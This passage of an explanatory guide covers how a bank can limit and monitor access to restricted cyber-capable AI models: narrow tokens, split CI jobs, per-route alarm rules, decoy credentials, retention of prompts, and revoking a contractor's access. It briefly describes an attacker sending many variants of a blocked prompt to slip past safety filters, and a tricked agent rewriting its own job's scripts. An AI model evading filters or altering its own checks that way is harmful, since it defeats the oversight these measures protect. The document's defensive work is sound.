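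A single token for both services would make this worse. Jones and colleagues point out that a token requested for several services carries every requested permission at every service. If the agent requested "read" and "write" in one token for the model service and the code store, it would get both permissions on both services, including the ability to change things on the model service.

Anthropic gives an example of a narrower token for jobs that run on GitHub. The token service accepts a job only if it comes from the main branch of one named repository (the official version of one project's code). It then issues a token that lasts ten minutes and works only for one service account in one workspace. GitHub separately controls what the job can do with the code, and in the example the job can only read it.

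The choice of branch determines whether a developer can use the model without approval. Suppose 300 of the bank's developers can create branches but only five can approve changes to the main one. If the rule accepted jobs from any branch, any of the 300 could use a job to ask the model for exploits. Anthropic's narrower rule requires the job to come from a version that one of the five has approved.

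This protection fails if the agent can change the main branch itself, because a tricked agent could rewrite the scripts that its own job runs. The bank can avoid this by splitting the work:

1. The first job has the model token and can read the code but not change it. It produces a suggested patch.
2. A second job has no access to the model. It saves the patch on a separate branch, runs the usual tests and asks for a review.
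3. One of the five approvers reads the patch and decides whether to add it to the main branch.

The split avoids LiteLLM's mistake of giving an agent tool all the account owner's permissions. Someone who stole the first job's credentials could prompt the model for up to ten minutes but couldn't change any code, while someone who stole the second job's credentials could propose a bad patch but couldn't use the model.

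The split doesn't make the patch safe. A model that is good at finding subtle flaws may also be able to write them, and the reviewer could miss one. Reviewing also takes time. At 15 minutes each, 40 patches a day would take the approvers ten hours in total. They would soon want to approve patches automatically, which would give the agent write access to the main branch again. The bank would do better to limit the agent to the number of patches people can read.

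### When narrow limits get in the way

Many engineers object that narrow credentials interrupt legitimate work, often when it is most urgent. An analyst responding to an attack may move to a backup server and find that its address isn't on the allowlist. If the bank's login system goes down, programs with one-hour tokens can't renew them and stop within the hour, while a seven-day key might have lasted through the outage. Someone then grants an exception, such as a whole range of addresses or a 24-hour token, and nobody removes it afterwards. These exceptions accumulate, leaving the bank's rules weaker than they look.

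Broad keys also cause outages, and these are harder to predict. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026), an article promoting GitGuardian's approach, attributes the slow removal of leaked secrets to this uncertainty. A security engineer can see that a leaked key is dangerous but usually can't tell which services will fail without it. When each program has its own key, the engineer knows which program will stop. Renewing tokens every hour also tests that replacement works, whereas a team that has never replaced a key may discover a problem only in an emergency.

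Limits on who can use a credential, in which workspace and when are usually worth setting first, because they block many kinds of misuse and rarely need changing. Detailed limits on actions take more work to maintain, and a team of three can reasonably leave them until later. The bank can put its backup server on the allowlist in advance and test it. Every exception should have a named owner and an end date. If people keep asking for the same exception, the normal limit is probably too tight.

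The article recommends cancelling an old key only after every program has switched to the new one and the team has checked that everything works. This is the right order for a planned replacement. But if someone has stolen a key to a restricted cyber model, the bank should cancel it first, even though the program using it will stop, because the thief can use the model for as long as the key works.

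## Monitoring each access path and cutting it off

A bank can cancel a stolen credential only after someone notices the theft. In April, the outsiders reportedly used Mythos for two weeks. In an unrelated breach in October 2026, Uber's systems raised no alert because the intruder had a supplier's valid credentials. Logs can reveal misuse of a valid login only if the bank knows what proper use of that access path looks like.

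### Why a vendor's login looks normal

Suppose the example bank keeps one log of every AI session by its staff, programs and vendors. At 2:10 a.m., a vendor's engineer logs in from home and prompts the restricted model. The log records a valid account, a successful login, a home internet address and a model the account is allowed to use. None of this is unusual for the bank as a whole, because its own analysts sometimes work nights from home and its programs run around the clock.

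This vendor's engineers all work from one office between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., so vendor activity outside those hours is very unusual. But a rule for the pooled log can't use those hours, because every analyst on the night shift would set off an alarm.

### Who holds which records

When a request passes through a vendor, usually no single company can see all of it. The table shows what each one typically records.

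| | Model's maker | Cloud platform | Customer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The account, if the person signs in directly | The cloud login | The employee behind each account | Which of its staff was working |
| Program | The key or service account | The access key and client software | The script or gateway that sent the request | Its own tools |
| Workspace | Yes | The cloud account or project | Yes, and what it is for | Only the one it works in |
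| Request number | Yes | Its own number | If its gateway saves the number | If its tools save the number |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the maker warns the bank about a request that came through the bank's gateway. The maker knows the request number, the time, the workspace and the gateway's credential. The bank looks up the number in its gateway log and finds a vendor account. The vendor then checks which engineer was using the account.

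If the gateway didn't save the request number, the bank has to match the records by time, which fails if the gateway forwarded 20 requests in the same second. Matching by time also requires the clocks to agree. OpenAI asks customers who report a failed request to include the time, time zone and request number. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends matching people by their permanent user ID, because email addresses can change.

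Some of these records exist only if the customer turns on recording. Anthropic offers organisations a feed of logins and administrative changes, which it keeps for six years, but recording starts only when the customer enables the feed, so a bank that enabled it after an incident would find nothing from before. The feed also leaves out people's interactions with the model, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*. It could show that an administrator created a workspace, but not which program sent prompts from it at 2:10 a.m. The bank needs its own gateway log to identify that program.

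Amazon's Bedrock has two addresses that programs can send requests to. The bank's Amazon log records model calls to one of them by default. For the other, called bedrock-mantle, the customer has to turn on this recording and pay for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. Calls to the two addresses also appear under different names in the log, so an alarm that searches only for the name used by the first address misses every call to bedrock-mantle.

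Amazon customers can also label each request with a team or project, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for request-level usage attribution* (2026) describes. These labels make it easy to separate the routes, but the program sending the request sets them, so an intruder could choose a misleading one. The bank should sort sessions by login or access key and use the labels only as a convenience.

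### One improper session in 10,000

Suppose the bank has 10,000 AI sessions a day, and one of them is improper. A general rule catches that session but also flags 1% of the proper ones, or about 100, so only about one alarm in 101 is real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the false ones take up about 25 hours a day, which is full-time work for about three people.

Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 as the *base-rate fallacy*. People hear "1% false alarms" and assume an alarm is probably real, forgetting how rare real attacks are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still flagged about one harmless event in 100, and the best about one in 1,000. Even at one in 1,000, the bank would get ten false alarms for each real one.

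*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models for detecting attackers who misuse a computer's built-in tools. The models produced far more false alarms than the researchers expected. The researchers still thought it better for analysts to review the extra alarms than to tighten the models and miss an attack. That makes sense for a bank with enough analysts, but people who have just dismissed 60 false alarms may not look closely at the next one.

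Splitting the log by route doesn't reduce the number of flagged sessions if the rule stays the same. If the vendor accounts for 200 of the sessions, the general rule flags about two of those and 98 of the others, so the total is still 100.

The total falls when each route gets its own rules. The bank could flag any vendor session that takes place outside office hours, comes from a network other than the vendor's office, or is run by anyone not on a list of eight named engineers. The next table assumes that one in 1,000 legitimate vendor sessions breaks one of these rules. Programs are even more predictable, because each runs on a known server and uses one model. The bank's own staff are the least predictable, so their rules have to be looser.

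| Route | Sessions a day | False alarms under the general rule | Proper sessions flagged by the route's own rules | False alarms under those rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank staff | 2,800 | 28 | 0.5% | 14 |
| Programs | 7,000 | 70 | 0.01% | 0.7 |
| Vendor | 200 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | | About 15 |

Checking 15 alarms takes less than four hours. The vendor's rules produce a false alarm about once every five days, so a person can look at each one properly. If the vendor's engineer logs in from home at 2:10 a.m., the person who receives the alarm has few others to check.

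These rates are invented, and the comparison assumes that the new rules still catch the improper session. They might miss it, because an engineer who misused the model from the office at 11 a.m. would break none of the vendor's rules. The bank can also keep applying the general rule to the vendor's sessions, which would add about two false alarms a day.

The vendor also has to tell the bank in advance about changes such as an office move, which would otherwise make all 200 sessions set off alarms the next morning. If legitimate work never breaks a particular rule, the bank should use that rule to block sessions at login instead of sending an alarm after they start.

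### Shared accounts

When two people use the same account, its activity shows two sets of habits. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) used this to distinguish intruders from the owners of stolen work accounts. The researchers, who worked with the security company Barracuda Networks, recorded where each person usually logged in and which browsers they used, then looked for logins that didn't fit. They report few false alarms but don't claim the method would catch an intruder who was trying to evade it.

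Software can also look for signs that someone else is using an account by comparing behavior after login. *You Are Not My Teammate* (2026) looked for sudden changes in playing style in an online team game, where people lend their accounts to better players. The method caught eight of ten accounts that the researchers had set up as a test. With so few accounts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Security analysts may be harder to tell apart than game players, because their requests change with every case.

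Both methods look for a change, so they can miss an account that several people have used since its first day. In April, the group reportedly started using Mythos on launch day, when nobody had any history with it. The bank can also run simpler checks that don't need a history, such as looking for two sessions open at once on different machines, or for an account in use while its owner is on leave. Neither check would catch two colleagues who take turns at one desk.

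### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or *honeytoken*, is a fake key or password that nobody has a proper reason to use. The bank leaves it where a thief might look, such as in an old settings file, and gets an alert if anyone tries it. Honest use is rare, so decoys cause few false alarms. A decoy can also reveal a theft the bank missed, because the alert comes when the thief uses the key, even if weeks later on another computer. The bank should leave decoys out of its own security scans, because some scanners test every key they find.

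*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives k/(m + k) as the chance that a thief who picks at random among m real credentials and k decoys will pick a decoy. With two real credentials and eight decoys, that chance is 80%. If the alarm works 95% of the time, the chance of catching the thief on the first try is 76%. Adding decoys makes the thief more likely to pick one, but doesn't make the alarm more reliable.

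A thief who can tell real keys from decoys will avoid the decoys. *PHANTOM* (2026) tested decoys against three simulated scanners of the kind thieves might use. The scanners spotted 39.1% of decoys made from a standard template, but only 13% of those tailored to an organisation's names and habits.

Decoys don't help against people who already have a valid login, such as the contractor in April, who had no need to search for a key. But a model's maker could use a decoy to detect people guessing model names, by inventing a name that fits its usual naming pattern and watching for anyone who requests it.

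### Access reviews

In an access review, an organisation checks whether people still need the permissions they have. *A Study on the Security Requirements Analysis* (2024) sets out the usual steps. The organisation chooses which permissions to review, starting with the most sensitive, and decides how often to review them. Reviewers then remove unnecessary permissions and record what they checked and changed.

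Reviews find problems that no alarm would, such as a former project member who still has access but hasn't used it. They miss anything that starts and ends between two reviews. They also miss shared accounts, because a permissions list shows one name per account.

A manager who receives 400 permissions to check will probably approve them all. The bank can get better answers by reviewing only the 50 people who can reach the restricted model, perhaps every week, and removing anyone whose manager doesn't give a current reason for their access. The review should also cover unused invitations, since an Anthropic invitation stays valid for 21 days. Customers who use Anthropic's platform through Amazon can't list members or keys through Anthropic's administrative interface, so they have to review their Amazon permissions instead.

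### The dispute over data retention

Names, times and networks can reveal an intruder. To find out what the intruder asked the model, somebody has to have kept the prompts.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and replies from its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, on every platform that offers the models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a blocked prompt, hoping that one gets through. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some misuse involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and that such misuse is hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour over time.

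Anthropic's staff can't normally read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and their access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

The Cyber Verification Program also requires retention by default. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without retention. On Bedrock, only organisations with an exemption can use the programme because, according to Anthropic, Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of automated safety flags that the programme normally requires.

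That seems to conflict with AWS's *Data retention*, which describes Amazon's own staff reviewing prompts to Claude Fable models. Anthropic may mean that its own reviewers can't see the prompts, since Amazon doesn't share the content with Anthropic. In June, Bedrock customers had to let Anthropic receive their prompts, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), but Amazon has since dropped that arrangement.

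Many customers object that they have promised to keep this material confidential. Law firms hold privileged documents, and banks hold information that only certain employees may see. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that using a Mythos-class model would void a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic. Anthropic had expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. The objection is especially strong for a restricted cyber model because its prompts may describe unpatched flaws, and a month of prompts from many companies would be very valuable to a thief.

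Anthropic's proposed answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the prompts in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search recent traffic for signs of misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer, whose own staff must investigate them. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

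The system was not yet generally available on 2 December. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable models with zero retention, but on Bedrock this lasts only until 31 December, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A bank that relies on zero retention on Bedrock should find out what will apply to its account in January.

Storage in the customer's cloud largely resolves the confidentiality objection. It works less well if the customer is dishonest, or if an intruder controls the cloud account and can delete the evidence. Anthropic's real-time filters would still apply, but the customer would investigate the flags.

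OpenAI's similar system, Private Safety Processing, also hides prompts from OpenAI's staff, but OpenAI receives the type and severity of each flag and can act on it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says customers can share more if they want to appeal. OpenAI generally requires this system for Daybreak projects with zero data retention. For a restricted model, it seems better for the maker to learn of a serious flag even when the customer would prefer to ignore it.

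Even with zero retention, a bank can use the vendor's rules in the example, because they don't depend on prompts. But it would find it much harder to catch an approved analyst who made an improper request during normal hours, unless it kept its own copy of the prompts.

### Cutting off access step by step

Suppose the bank decides at 2 p.m. to remove a contractor who can reach the model in several ways. The bank uses Claude Enterprise as well as Claude Console, and its procedure has five steps:

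1. **Disable the account.** The bank does this in its own login system. If it only removed the contractor from Anthropic's member list, automatic setup could add them back at their next login.
2. **End live sessions.** An administrator signs the contractor out of Claude on every device. This has to come after the first step, because a signed-out user can otherwise log in again immediately.
3. **Cancel tokens and keys.** The bank cancels every key that the contractor created or could read, and removes any rule that lets the contractor's programs get new tokens. Short-lived tokens that are already in use may last a little longer.
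4. **Close partner routes.** The bank removes the contractor from the gateway and from any cloud account linked to the programme. It asks each vendor to do the same and to confirm the time.
5. **Test every path.** A tester tries each route on the access map with the old credentials. Every attempt should fail.

If a thief has only a copied key, the bank should start with the third step.

The second step, signing someone out everywhere, ends their sessions and cancels the tokens that apps such as Claude Code hold for that organisation, according to Anthropic's *User management*. This almost always happens at once, and within an hour at most. But Claude Code sessions in the cloud keep running, and tasks the person scheduled keep starting new ones. A login already in progress can also finish up to five minutes later, so the bank may have to repeat the request. Nobody else can sign out the organisation's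 primary owner, and an administrator who wants to sign people out with a program has to create its key beforehand.

API keys keep working after a sign-out. Removing the person from a Console organisation stops their personal keys, but not keys that belong to a workspace or a service account. With OpenAI, the bank has to switch off access through the workspace and through API projects separately. OpenAI advises waiting about 10 minutes after a workspace change and 15 after a project change before testing.

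An outage or a mistyped address can also make the test request fail, so the tester should send the same harmless prompt with a working credential at the same time. If that succeeds and the old credential fails, the path is probably closed. The bank should also search its logs for any successful request by the contractor after 2 p.m.

### Measuring how long it takes

The most useful measure is the time from the decision to the moment the last path stops working. The bank's results might look like this:

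| Path | Stops working | Minutes after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| New logins | 2:04 p.m. | 4 |
| Token in Claude Code | 2:07 p.m. | 7 |
| Browser sessions | 2:12 p.m. | 12 |
| Workspace API key | 2:25 p.m. | 25 |
| Account on the supplier's gateway | 4:30 p.m. | 150 |
| Scheduled task in the cloud | 5:10 p.m. | 190 |

Cutting off all of the contractor's access took 190 minutes. The average of about 65 minutes would be misleading because the contractor could still use the model through the scheduled task for two hours after that. The table also shows what to fix. The supplier took two and a half hours to respond, and nobody knew about the scheduled task until the tester found it.

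The bank should separately record the time from the first improper request to the decision. If that time is two weeks, cutting the delay after the decision from 190 minutes to 25 reduces the total by less than 1%, so better monitoring would help far more.

Before the next practice run, the bank could arrange to disable gateway accounts without waiting for the supplier. It could also add scheduled tasks to its access map. The workspace key would then probably be the last path to close, after 25 minutes, unless a Claude Code token lasted the full hour that Anthropic allows for.
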